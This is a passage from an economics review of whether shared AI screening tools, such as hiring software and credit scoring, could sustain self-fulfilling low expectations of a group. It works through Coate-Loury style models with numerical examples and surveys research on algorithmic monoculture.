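# Self-fulfilling beliefs in shared AI screening: can a few gatekeepers make their own predictions come true?

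## The question, and what would have to be true

A self-fulfilling belief changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the belief true. Economists have used the idea since the early 1970s to explain how two groups of equally able people can end up with different skills and jobs. Employers expect little of one group, so its members see little point in training, and the employers turn out to be right. Economists developed the theory for markets with many separate employers, each forming its own opinion. Employers, lenders and schools now leave part of that judgment to software, often the same software. The question is whether a few software suppliers could sustain a low expectation of one group across a whole market.

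Suppose a nineteen-year-old wants office work in her town. A bookkeeping course would cost $2,000 and take up most of her evenings for a year. She knows that eight of the ten firms within reach screen applications with the same program, and friends from her neighbourhood tell her that it rejects nearly all of them, whether or not they have taken the course. If they are right, the course would improve her chances at only two of the ten firms, and she may sensibly decide not to take it. If her friends all reason the same way, few applicants from the neighbourhood will know bookkeeping. The program's low estimate of them will then be accurate, and its supplier will have no obvious reason to change the program.

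Screening means sorting applicants before anyone knows how they would turn out. A screener can be a manager, a loan officer or an algorithm. A gatekeeper is a screener, or the supplier of one, whose judgments determine access to many employers, lenders or schools. Investment is the money, time or effort a person spends before screening to become better qualified, which includes building up a repayment record as well as taking the bookkeeping course. The standard is the rule for whom to accept, and it is lenient if it accepts people whose results are unclear and strict if it rejects them.

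### Phelps and Arrow

Statistical discrimination means treating people according to beliefs about their group because their individual quality is hard to observe. Employers can do this without disliking anyone, whereas in the older economic account they prefer not to hire certain people. Statistical discrimination has two versions, and the difference between them matters throughout the rest of this report.

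Edmund Phelps published the first in 1972. As Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets it out, an employer sees an applicant's group and an imperfect test result, and combines them:

estimate = w × test result + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reliability of the test. Two people with the same result get different estimates if their groups differ in average quality, or if the test measures one group less precisely than the other. In the second case, the estimate is too low for strong candidates from the less precisely measured group and too high for weak ones. If pay equals the estimate, those errors cancel and both groups earn the same on average.

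That reassurance does not extend to yes-or-no decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) gives an example in which half of the men and half of the women who apply for a job are qualified. Among men, 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified pass a test; among women, the figures are 60% and 40%. A man who passes is therefore qualified with probability 4/5, and a woman who passes with probability 3/5. The employer loses twice as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one, so it needs a probability of at least 2/3 and hires every man who passes but no women.

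In that example, half of the women remain qualified whatever the employer does. The second version, which goes back to Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971), drops this assumption. People become qualified by investing, and whether investing is worthwhile depends on what the screener believes. The groups can start out identical, and the test can be equally good for both. In Patty and Penn's extreme case, an employer convinced that nobody in a group is qualified will hire none of them, so nobody in the group has a reason to invest, and the employer's belief is correct. The same employer may correctly expect plenty of investment from another group.

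Each of these situations is an equilibrium, a state in which the screener's belief is correct and nobody gains by acting differently. In the low-investment equilibrium, the standard is strict and few people are qualified, while in the high-investment equilibrium the same people face a lenient standard and many are qualified. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published the best-known mathematical model of this idea in 1993.

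The two versions can also combine. If the women in the hiring example had to invest in becoming qualified, none of them would have a reason to, since passing the test gets them nothing. The flaw in measurement would then produce a real difference in skill. Patty and Penn credit Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz with first adding investment to Phelps's model, in 1983.

### Self-fulfilling, and not merely biased

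A screener who thinks that 30% of a group is qualified, when the true figure is 50%, is biased in the ordinary sense, and good data on the whole group would expose the error. In Arrow's version, the belief is accurate once the equilibrium has settled, so an audit of its accuracy would find no error. Onuchic therefore treats models of false belief as a separate family. An accurate belief is self-fulfilling if, had the screener expected more, more people would have invested and the higher expectation would also have been correct.

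A false belief can start the process. The 30% may be wrong at first and become correct once enough people have given up on training. After that, no one can tell from current data that it was ever wrong.

The distinction also changes what a remedy has to do. On a cynical reading of Phelps, which Onuchic describes without endorsing, the employer makes efficient use of poor information and there is little to fix. Arrow's equilibrium is a coordination failure, so employers and workers could both do better if they changed their behaviour together. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025), a study of social networks and inequality, treats statistical discrimination as a poverty trap that a group cannot escape even with the resources to invest, because the stereotype remains. That is right for one person acting alone, because a grant for the bookkeeping course would not change the eight firms'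 answer. It is less clearly right for a whole neighbourhood, since enough newly trained applicants might eventually make the firms revise their beliefs.

### What gatekeepers can share

Shared screening means many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related algorithms. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and the term covers at least four arrangements.

Several employers may use the same model. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games, and found that some employers used the same model. An applicant to two such employers gets the same score twice, so the second application barely improves their chances. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe the case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil publicized.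 After several employers rejected him, Behm learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

More often, the employers share a vendor but use different models. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each client to distinguish the client's own employees, at least 50 people already in the role, from random profiles in the pymetrics database. Two clients' models were therefore trained on different employees but used the same games and pool of comparison profiles.

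Screeners can also share data, either about the applicant or about the past cases their models learned from. For example, pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that period. A credit score is also shared data about the applicant. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses shared training data, in the case where a small group of qualified people happens to be missing from the sample. If the group makes up one person in a thousand, a sample of a thousand people has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, however accurate the model is overall. If five firms each drew a separate sample of that size, the chance that all five would miss the group would be below 1%.

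The fourth possibility is that products that look unrelated are built on the same language model. The evidence on sharing is more mixed here. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that shared training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but the effect of a shared general-purpose model depended on how developers adapted it to the task. Training only a thin layer on top of the shared model produced more uniform outcomes than retraining the whole model.

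Even different language models may judge applicants similarly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a market of 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently and at random. Some of that gap is harmless, since any competent screeners will agree about plainly unsuitable candidates, but Kim and colleagues also found that the models' errors are correlated, even between models from different companies.

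### A shared score is not a shared standard

Credit scoring shows why the two need separating. According to myFICO's *What is a Credit Score?*, 90% of top US lenders use scores from FICO, the dominant scoring company, but each lender sets its own criteria, so no single minimum score applies to all of them. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explains in *What is a credit score?* that each person also has more than one score, because the number varies with the data and the scoring model.

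Mortgages came closer to a shared standard. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from US lenders, runs an automated underwriting system that lenders use for most of their loans, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Until November 2025, a borrower needed a credit score of at least 620 to qualify through it. Fannie Mae then replaced that figure with a minimum based on the system's own assessment of credit risk, according to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025). Every lender that uses the system still shares the same standard, and Fannie Mae publishes the list of factors, but an assessment based on many factors is harder for a borrower to aim for than a single published score.

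The difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to invest. Suppose five lenders use the same score but set their cutoffs at 580, 620, 660, 700 and 740. A borrower at 610 already qualifies with one lender. Ten more points would qualify her with a second, and another 40 with a third. If all five set the cutoff at 700, the first ten points gain her nothing. Someone just below 700 then has a lot to gain from a small improvement, while someone far below it may decide the effort is pointless. Employers that share hiring software can also use its scores differently. Bommasani and colleagues counted a pymetrics score under 0.5 as a rejection, on the company's advice, but some clients sorted applicants into three or five bands instead.

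### Five conditions

For shared screening to fix a self-fulfilling belief in place, five things have to be true together.

1. Many decisions rest on shared screening. What counts is the share of the openings that a given person could realistically try for, which may be far from the national figure. With one firm in ten on the program, the nineteen-year-old would have little to worry about.

2. Its verdicts agree more than separate screeners' would. Human managers also agree a good deal, because they want similar things and hold similar prejudices, so the comparison is never with zero. Nor does agreement settle how many people go without. Hedden and Raghavan argue that with a fixed number of jobs the same number of candidates ends up jobless either way, and that sharing changes which ones.

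3. People perceive the standard and change their investment. A rumour about the program can do this as well as knowledge of it. The change has to be in real qualifications, since learning to game the score leaves the belief about skills untouched. Hedden and Raghavan add that a decent algorithm would take account of things people can alter, such as education, in which case effort still pays.

4. The change goes towards the belief and not against it. A stricter standard may persuade someone to give up, or to take a second course in order to clear it. Patty and Penn are careful here, writing that a higher bar reduces the reward for effort only in some situations.

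5. The screener's learning does not undo the result. A screener that keeps meeting skilled people from the group ought to revise its estimate. Selective feedback stands in the way: the screener learns how accepted applicants turn out, never how rejected ones would have. Onuchic surveys models in which a small initial difference between workers fades under one kind of feedback and grows under another.

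A system can be biased, or closely match the verdicts of others, without meeting conditions 3 to 5. Most research on algorithmic fairness cannot show whether a system meets them because, as Patty and Penn observe, researchers in that field usually take people's traits as given and study how well the algorithm sorts them. In the pymetrics records, 4% of the people who applied to ten positions got a negative recommendation for every one, more than chance would produce. Economists would want to know what those people did next, such as whether any gave up on a course. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that repeated rejection may discourage applicants, but their data, which consist of game results and scores, don't include this.

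The gap is wider still in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which had language models from ten companies choose between pairs of job candidates. It compared each model before and after its developer trained it further for use. The further training made the models' choices more alike and raised the share of candidates whom all ten rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. It also made the models less likely to pick older candidates. These results are evidence of agreement and bias, and they bear on condition 2. However, the candidates were profiles that the researchers had generated from labour-market data, so the study could not observe whether screening leads people to decide against evening classes.

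## The basic model, worked through with numbers

Arrow described how a low expectation could confirm itself. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, used a model to work out when this happens and when it doesn't. In their model, employers assign each worker to either a demanding, better-paid job or routine work. The same reasoning applies to hiring, with rejection in place of routine work.

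The model has many identical employers, who all hold the same beliefs, and two groups of workers that they can tell apart. Events run in a fixed order:

1. Each person has a private cost of becoming qualified. Costs differ from person to person, but both groups have the same mix of costs.
2. Each person decides whether to invest, without knowing which employer they will meet.
3. Chance pairs people with employers. The employer sees an applicant's group and a test result, but not whether the applicant invested. Qualified people tend to do better on the test, which is noisy in the same way for both groups.
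4. The employer hires or rejects the applicant.
5. A qualified hire brings the employer a gain and an unqualified one a loss. Whoever gets the job enjoys its full value, qualified or not.

Take the employer's decision first. It starts with a belief π, the share of the group that it thinks is qualified, and combines this with the test result using Bayes' rule:

probability that the applicant is qualified = π × q / [π × q + (1 − π) × u]

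Here q is how often qualified people get that result and u is how often unqualified people do. The employer hires if this probability times the gain from a good hire is at least the remaining probability times the loss from a bad one. A lower π reduces the probability for any result that leaves doubt, so an employer with a low opinion of a group requires better results from its members.

Applicants respond to the standard. For them,

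return to investing = value of the job × (chance of getting it if qualified − chance if unqualified)

and a person invests if the return covers their cost. The standard therefore determines how many people invest. In equilibrium, the belief survives the round trip: the employer believes π, sets the standard that suits π, and a share π of the group then invests. If two different values of π pass this test, employers can hold one belief about one group and the other belief about the other, and be right about both.

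### A running example

The following numbers are an illustration, built on a special case that Coate and Loury worked through with symbols. Investment costs run evenly from 0 to 100, so a return of 30 would lead 30% of people to invest. The job is worth 100. The test has three possible results:

| | Pass | Unclear | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Unqualified | 0% | 20% | 80% |

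A good hire gains the employer 1 and a bad hire loses it 2.5.

Only qualified people pass and only unqualified people fail, so the employer just has to decide whether to be lenient or strict about unclear results.

Under the lenient standard, a qualified applicant is certain to get the job and an unqualified one has a 20% chance. Investing raises an applicant's chance by 80 percentage points, so investing is worth 80, and 80% of people invest. Under the strict standard, a qualified applicant has a 40% chance and an unqualified one has none. Investing is then worth 40, and 40% invest.

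Would the employer want to keep each standard? Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants are qualified. Of those 80, 48 get unclear results, along with 4 of the 20 unqualified. Hiring all 52 gains 48 and loses 10, so leniency pays. If only 40 in 100 are qualified, the unclear results come from 24 qualified and 12 unqualified people. Hiring them gains 24 and loses 30, so the employer should reject them. The break-even point is where

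0.6 × π = 2.5 × 0.2 × (1 − π)

which gives π = 5/11, or about 45%. Expecting 80%, the employer is lenient and 80% invest. Expecting 40%, it is strict and 40% invest. Both beliefs are correct, and the people are the same in each case.

The employer's profit per applicant shows why it has no reason to move from either position:

| | 80% qualified | 40% qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient standard | 0.70 | 0.10 |
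| Strict standard | 0.32 | 0.16 |

In each column, the standard that produced that share of qualified people is also the more profitable one. But the employer earns 0.70 in the high-investment equilibrium and only 0.16 in the low one. Applicants also do better in the high one, averaging 52 after investment costs, compared with 8 in the low one. Even someone with a cost of 90, who never invests, has a 20% chance of the job under the lenient standard and no chance under the strict one. Coate and Loury prove that whenever the model has several equilibria, both sides prefer the one with more investment.

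### Why nobody climbs out alone

An employer stuck at 40% might understand all of this and still be unable to change it. If it alone starts hiring people with unclear results, its profit falls from 0.16 to 0.10. Applicants don't know which employer they will meet, so one lenient firm among many barely changes their incentive to train. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together, or the government would have to step in. A single screener that handled most applications would be in a different position, which the next section examines.

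Applicants have a similar problem. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, point out that a person who trains also slightly improves employers' opinion of everyone else in the group. She bears the whole cost of training but gets only a small share of that benefit, so she ignores it when deciding whether to train.

Both equilibria are also stable against small errors in employers' beliefs. If employers wrongly believe that 43% of the group is qualified, they stay strict, 40% invest, and the belief returns to 40%. If they believe 50%, they become lenient, investment jumps to 80%, and the belief rises to 80% too. In this example, any belief below 45% leads to the low equilibrium and any belief above it leads to the high one. An error of six points is therefore enough to leave the low equilibrium, while leaving the high one takes an error of about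 35 points. This asymmetry depends on the numbers chosen here, and other numbers could reverse it.

The extreme case, in which nobody in a group invests, cannot occur in this example because a pass proves qualification. It becomes possible if even the best possible result leaves some doubt.

In this setting, all employers share one belief, so no optimistic firm competes with the pessimists. Coate and Loury acknowledge that competition might eventually weaken low expectations, particularly if workers could choose which employers to approach. In the example, a lenient firm loses money partly because it meets a random sample of applicants. It might do much better if it could advertise its leniency before people decided whether to train, and if those people could then apply to it.

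The number of jobs in the model is also unlimited. Moving from the low equilibrium to the high one raises hiring from 16 to 84 people per 100 applicants, and none of the extra hires displaces anyone. Having no limit is reasonable for loans, and perhaps for professional licences. It fits badly when a firm has only three vacancies, which is the kind of case behind Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs.

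### What the trap needs

Fang and Moro stress that the model need not have more than one equilibrium. The running example has more than one only if the break-even point, here 45%, falls between the 40% who invest under the strict standard and the 80% who invest under the lenient one. This holds as long as the employer loses between 2 and 12 times as much on a bad hire as it gains on a good one. Below 2, the employer uses the lenient standard even when only 40% are qualified, so the low equilibrium disappears. Above 12, it uses the strict standard even when 80% are qualified, so only the low equilibrium remains. The low equilibrium would also disappear if the job were worth 120, because 48% would then invest even under the strict standard. That is above the break-even point, so the employer would switch to the lenient standard.

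A more basic requirement is that the strict standard lowers the return to investing. It does here because qualified people get unclear results more often (60%) than unqualified people (20%), so rejecting everyone with an unclear result reduces qualified people's chances of acceptance more than unqualified people's.

Suppose instead that 40% of each type get an unclear result. Under the lenient standard, a qualified person is certain to get the job and an unqualified one has a 40% chance. Under the strict standard, the chances are 60% and zero. The difference is 60 points either way, so 60% invest whatever the employer believes, and only one belief can be correct. Patty and Penn use a test whose unclear result is equally likely for both types. They hold skill fixed, but letting people invest would not create a self-fulfilling belief in their example.

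A strict standard can instead encourage people to invest. If 20% of the qualified and 60% of the unqualified get unclear results, investing is worth 40 under the lenient standard and 80 under the strict one, because the unqualified gain more from leniency. With the same hiring costs as before, the only equilibrium is a strict employer facing a group that is 80% qualified.

When a test has many possible scores, raising the passing score encourages investment up to a point and then discourages it. The return to investing is zero if the employer hires everybody or nobody, and it peaks when the passing score is the one that qualified and unqualified people are equally likely to get. In Coate and Loury's model, at most one equilibrium can have a passing score below that peak. A group in a worse equilibrium than another group must therefore be above the peak, where a stricter standard discourages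 investment.

In a real screening program, the effect of a strict cutoff depends on who gets the doubtful scores. Suppose a hiring program doesn't recognize the certificate from the nineteen-year-old's bookkeeping course. Many people who took the course would get doubtful scores, and a strict cutoff would remove most of the course's value. If the doubtful scores came mainly from untrained people with well-written applications, the same cutoff would make the course more valuable. Knowing that a program is strict towards a group is therefore not enough to tell whether it makes training more or less valuable to them.

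### When wages can move

Coate and Loury hold wages fixed. Employers in their model earn more from applicants in the favoured group (0.70 against 0.16 in the example), so they would like to compete for those applicants by offering higher pay, or avoid the other group altogether. Coate and Loury assume that equal-pay and fair-hiring laws prevent both.

Arrow's original version let wages differ between groups. In Fang and Moro's description, a firm pays a fixed amount to find out whether a worker is skilled, and competition drives its profit to zero. The skilled wage then equals what a skilled worker produces, minus the cost of the test divided by the share of the group that is skilled. If a skilled worker produces 100 and the test costs 20, the wage is 75 in a group that is 80% skilled and 50 in a group that is 40% skilled. The lower wage gives the second group less reason to train. Fang and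 Moro point out that an unskilled worker would earn nothing in the skilled job, so it is unclear why one would take it.

*A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination* (Moro and Norman, 2004) closed the gap by having firms compete for workers based on their test results. Its larger change was to make the two jobs depend on each other. Firms need both complex work, which only qualified people can do, and simple work, which anyone can do. When more people in one group qualify, complex work becomes plentiful and its value falls relative to simple work. People in the other group then have less to gain from qualifying, and the groups end up in different jobs.

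With this change, groups can end up unequal even where a society with only one group would have a single equilibrium. The favoured group also gains from the inequality, because cheap simple labour makes its skilled work more productive. The disadvantaged group cannot move to a better equilibrium unless the favoured group moves to a worse one. When Moro and Norman assume that the two jobs do not depend on each other, these effects disappear and the inequality is again a pure coordination failure, as in Coate and Loury's model.

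### When looking carefully is costly

So far, every applicant has taken the same free test. *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality* (Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull, 2023) models a screener who chooses how carefully to examine each applicant, while applicants choose how much effort to put into acquiring skills. The model typically has several equilibria, and identical people in different categories can receive different treatment.

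Careless screening can sustain itself when testing costs money. Suppose the employer in the running example pays 0.20 for each test. If it believes a group is 80% qualified, testing yields a profit of 0.50 after the fee, compared with 0.30 from hiring everyone untested. If it believes a group is 40% qualified, testing earns 0.16 and costs 0.20, so the employer rejects everyone without testing them. Nobody in that group then has any reason to train, and the share of qualified people falls from 40% to zero.

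Automated screening is cheap, which weakens this version of the trap. With a fee of 0.01, an employer would gain by testing any group in which it expected more than 2.5% to be qualified. But this only brings us back to the original example, where the test was free and the group could still be stuck at 40%.

*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) goes further by letting the employer choose what to focus on. One employer must promote either Michael or Wendy. Each can work hard to raise their chance of being productive, and the employer pays more for more informative evaluations. In the paper's numerical example, Michael works hard and is productive with probability 0.8, while Wendy does not and is productive with probability 0.6. Using its best evaluation, the employer then promotes Michael 98% of the time when he is more productive, 74% when they are equally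 productive, and 9% when she is more productive.

Favouring Michael in ties doesn't hurt the employer, since both choices are equally good, and it saves the effort of telling a tie from a win. But it puts Wendy at a considerable disadvantage. Michael is usually productive, so if she becomes productive too, she usually turns a loss into a tie, and her chance of promotion rises from 2% to 26%. When Michael turns a loss into a tie, his chance rises from 9% to 74%. He therefore has more reason to work hard, which justifies favouring him.

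An impartial equilibrium always exists in this model. Both people work hard in it if attention is cheap, and neither does if attention is expensive. The discriminatory equilibrium appears only at intermediate costs. Cheaper attention therefore need not reduce discrimination, because a fall in its cost from very high to moderate can create a discriminatory equilibrium. Over part of the intermediate range, that equilibrium is also the employer's most profitable outcome, because nobody works hard in the impartial one. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, employers would prefer to leave the low equilibrium if they could do so together.

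### Ratings without investment

All of the models above depend on investment, which *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) leaves out. It describes an online market in which sellers switch between high and low quality at random, at the same rate in both groups. Each seller has a good or bad rating, and a wrong rating may be corrected after a sale. Buyers use rating and group to decide which sellers to approach.

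Suppose buyers prefer well-rated sellers from group 1. Those sellers trade more often, so the ones whose quality has slipped lose their good rating sooner. This makes a good rating in group 1 more trustworthy than the same rating in group 2, which justifies the buyers' preference. For example, suppose high-quality sellers become low-quality at a rate of once a year, and low-quality sellers become high-quality at the same rate. If sales expose an outdated good rating at a rate of twice a year, 75% of well-rated sellers are of high quality, compared with 90% if the rate is eight times a year.

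The loop does not work for badly rated sellers, because more attention also makes a bad rating more accurate, which makes those sellers look worse and sends buyers away again. The discriminatory outcome also does not always exist. Che and colleagues find it when buyers and sellers meet easily and ratings become more accurate at a moderate pace.

The rating system treats both groups identically here, and nobody gives up on training. An online market could therefore show a lasting and accurate difference in how far buyers trust each group's ratings without the change in behaviour that Coate and Loury describe. Finding such a difference would not show that people had been discouraged from investing in training.

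### Do groups really settle on different equilibria?

Moro and Norman doubt that pure coordination failure explains much real discrimination. In Coate and Loury's model, neither group's outcome affects the other's, so the favoured group would lose nothing if the disadvantaged group moved to the better equilibrium. It would then have been irrational for South Africa under apartheid, or the United States before the civil rights era, to bar people from certain professions. This is a strong objection about history, but it has less force against the idea that software could hold a group back, since that can happen without anyone wanting it. Still, the objection suggests that the model understates how many people might resist a change.

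Patty and Penn raise a different problem. The model doesn't explain why employers and applicants would both come to treat group membership as important, and in the same way, if it has nothing to do with ability. An extension by Hanming Fang, which Fang and Moro describe, gives a partial answer. Workers choose whether to take up a visible activity that is useless for the job. If employers favour those who do, people who find training easy gain the most from joining in, and the activity becomes a real sign of skill. That could work for an accent or a club membership, but it doesn't explain race or sex, which people do not choose in order to impress employers.

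The model also doesn't determine which equilibrium a group will reach. Fang and Moro say that most theories of this kind explain why inequality lasts but leave its origin to history, and Onuchic finds that economic theory explains little about which groups suffer discrimination. In the running example, history would determine employers' starting belief. Employers who began at 30%, perhaps because the law had until recently kept the group out of training, would settle at 40%, and those who began at 60% would settle at 80%.

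This makes the theory hard to test with data from a single point in time. Suppose that in a second group, 40% of people can qualify at a cost below 40 and everyone else faces a cost above 80. Under the strict standard, 40% of this group invest, as in the running example, with the same test results and the same profit for the employer. But no one else would invest under a lenient standard, so this group has only one equilibrium and its low share of qualified people is not self-fulfilling. To tell the two groups apart, someone would have to change the standard and see whether more people invest.

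## One shared screener compared with many separate ones

In Coate and Loury's model, employers all hold the same belief about a group, but each is too small to change what the group's members do. A supplier whose program screens applicants for most of a town's employers is large enough to change it. Few researchers have asked whether this makes a low-investment equilibrium harder or easier to leave, because the theory of shared screening developed from the question of whether employers who use the same algorithm end up with worse hires.

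### Worse hires from a better algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of firms' hires, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a ranking from the only vendor. The recruiters make independent errors, while the vendor's ranking is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

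If both firms use the vendor, the first to hire takes the top candidate on the vendor's list and the second gets the runner-up. If the second firm used its own recruiter instead, it would usually get the top candidate on a list no one had hired from. The result needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second candidate on the same list. The second firm must also do better when the first used a less accurate ranking, because such a ranking leaves more good candidates available. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though their combined hires would be better if both kept their recruiters.

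The loss can be small. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all job seekers are highly productive and two firms can each hire a quarter of the total. Each firm's software reads either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If one firm uses CVs and the other uses letters, 73% of their hires are highly productive, compared with 69% if both use the same source.

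With many firms, the gap can grow. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a market where every firm values the same qualities, applicants differ in which firm they like best, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus some random error and makes an offer to anyone above a cutoff. With shared screening, all firms see the same error, so an applicant gets a job only if that one score is high enough. With separate screening, the errors differ between firms, and an applicant gets a job if their best score is high enough. As the number of firms grows, the best score becomes a very good guide to true value, and almost all the jobs go to the strongest applicants. This result requires large errors to be rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan note that if very large errors are common, separate screening with many firms ends up giving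 every applicant the same chance.

In this model, applicants' average satisfaction with their match is higher under a shared screener, because anyone whose score clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite. The same number of people find jobs under both systems, because firms always fill their places. But some strong applicants who would almost certainly have found a job under separate screening risk finding none under a shared screener.

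Applicants in Peng and Garg's model cannot improve themselves, but the result suggests how incentives would differ if they could. With many separate firms, a small improvement could take someone just below the threshold from almost no chance of a job to near certainty, while someone far below it would gain nothing from the same effort. A shared score with a lot of error would spread the reward for improving more evenly. Separate screening could therefore discourage the people who start furthest behind, even though it identifies the best candidates more accurately.

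### Firms that work around a shared score

Two more recent papers make shared screening look less harmful, provided that firms can react to it. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026), firms with limited time for interviews all see the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's probability of passing an interview. If they all interview the top scorers, they compete for the same few people. Suppose three firms interview an applicant with a score of 0.9, and their interviews always agree. Each firm then has a 0.3 chance of hiring that person. A firm would do better to interview someone with a score of 0.4 whom no other firm has approached.

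Strategic firms therefore spread out, sometimes interviewing the top tenth of applicants and the third tenth while skipping the second. When there are many firms with few interview slots, this leads to several times as many hires, close to what a central planner could achieve. But a firm would need hundreds of observations to work out from its own records which applicants its competitors are pursuing, so Baek and colleagues conclude that the platform would have to provide this information.

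Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, generalise the 2021 model and show that if firms choose freely among shared and private rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best possible choice of rankings would give. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The guarantee holds for any number of firms, but it requires every ranking to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings are biased enough to break this condition, the guarantee weakens, and in extreme cases the loss has no limit.

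All of these papers take applicants' quality as given. In Baek and colleagues' model, for instance, an applicant's chance of passing an interview is a fixed trait. Because applicants in these models don't choose whether to invest in becoming qualified, the results can't show whether sharing a screener would sustain a low-investment equilibrium. Recent preprints seem to include no model that compares shared with separate screening and also lets applicants make that choice, though an economics journal may have published one.

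### Employers that count the response

Two papers come close to comparing one shared screener with many separate ones. The first, *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024), uses Coate and Loury's model to compare two kinds of employer. A reactive employer sets the best standard for the applicants it currently sees. An anticipating employer works out how many people would train under each possible standard and chooses the most profitable standard. Under the paper's assumptions, the anticipating employer earns at least as much as the reactive one and ends up with a more skilled workforce.

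An anticipating employer can also end the gap between groups. Somerstep and colleagues show that if a test separates qualified from unqualified people almost perfectly and wages are high enough, a reactive employer may settle into treating two identical groups very differently, while an anticipating employer brings both to nearly the same high level of skill. They then simulated a more complicated market, in which skill varies by degrees and the groups affect each other. Workers were generally more skilled under anticipating employers but worse off on average. An employer that profits from skill has no reason to consider what workers give up to acquire it. Discrimination was about as common as before.

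How much a firm gains from anticipating people's response to its algorithm depends on its size. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the most it can change people's behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm. They prove that a firm with little of this power gains little from anticipating the response. If each person deals with one of many similar firms at random, each firm's power shrinks as the number of firms grows, and the market approaches a state in which every firm fits its algorithm to the people it sees. If the firms colluded, they would together have the power of a monopoly. A shared supplier that set the standard for all of its clients could give them the same combined power without any agreement between them.

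### A gatekeeper with part of the market

The running example can show how large a gatekeeper would have to be. The extensions below are illustrations that use the same costs and test results as before. Employers take the share of qualified applicants as given unless stated otherwise.

Suppose each worker meets one employer at random, and every employer is strict, so 40% of people invest. One gatekeeper, which sets the standard for a share m of all openings, now becomes lenient and makes this known. Investing is worth 80 at those openings and 40 elsewhere:

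return to investing = 80m + 40(1 − m) = 40 + 40m

An employer with 1% of openings that becomes lenient raises investment from 40% to 40.4%. Leniency breaks even at about 45%, so the employer loses money and goes back to being strict. A gatekeeper with 20% of openings raises investment to 48%. It then earns 0.22 per applicant, up from 0.16, and the remaining employers would also gain by becoming lenient. If they follow, investment across the market rises to 80%. A gatekeeper needs about 14% of openings to start this process.

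If a gatekeeper takes applicants' response into account, it gains from leniency at any share of openings above 10%. Between 10% and 14%, however, it could earn more by turning strict again once applicants have trained. With 12% of openings, for example, leniency raises investment to 44.8% and profit to 0.172 per applicant, but turning strict after applicants have trained would raise profit to 0.179. If applicants expect the gatekeeper to do this, they will not train.

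A large market share does not help a gatekeeper that only reacts to the current applicants. Even if it controlled every opening, it would see that 40% of applicants are qualified, calculate that leniency earns 0.10 and strictness 0.16, and stay strict. To discover the better equilibrium, it would have to accept the lower profit from leniency until people had finished training. A software supplier may have even less reason to try this, because its fees come from employers, who would bear the early losses and might switch to another product.

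A gatekeeper could also become strict by mistake in a market where everyone else is lenient. Investment would then fall to 80 − 40m percent, where m is the gatekeeper's share of openings. If the gatekeeper had half the openings, investment would fall to 60%, and strictness would still be a mistake because the gatekeeper would earn 0.24 instead of the 0.40 it could earn by being lenient. Investment would fall far enough to justify the strict standard, and lead the remaining employers to adopt it too, only if the gatekeeper had more than about 86% of openings.

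These figures don't show that large gatekeepers are more likely to help than to harm, because the break-even point in the example happens to lie close to the low equilibrium. If a bad hire cost six times what a good one earned, the break-even point would be 67%. A gatekeeper would then need more than two thirds of all openings to lift the market out of the low equilibrium, but just over one third to push it back down.

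The calculation also assumes that applicants cannot choose whom to approach. Hardt and colleagues model two firms competing for people who always go to the one offering them more. Competition pushes each firm to the lowest standard it can sustain, and neither can influence how people behave. In such a market, even a gatekeeper with half the business could not hold people to a strict standard for long.

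### Two applications, one job

Most people apply to more than one employer. Suppose each worker now applies to two of many small employers, chosen at random, and needs only one offer.

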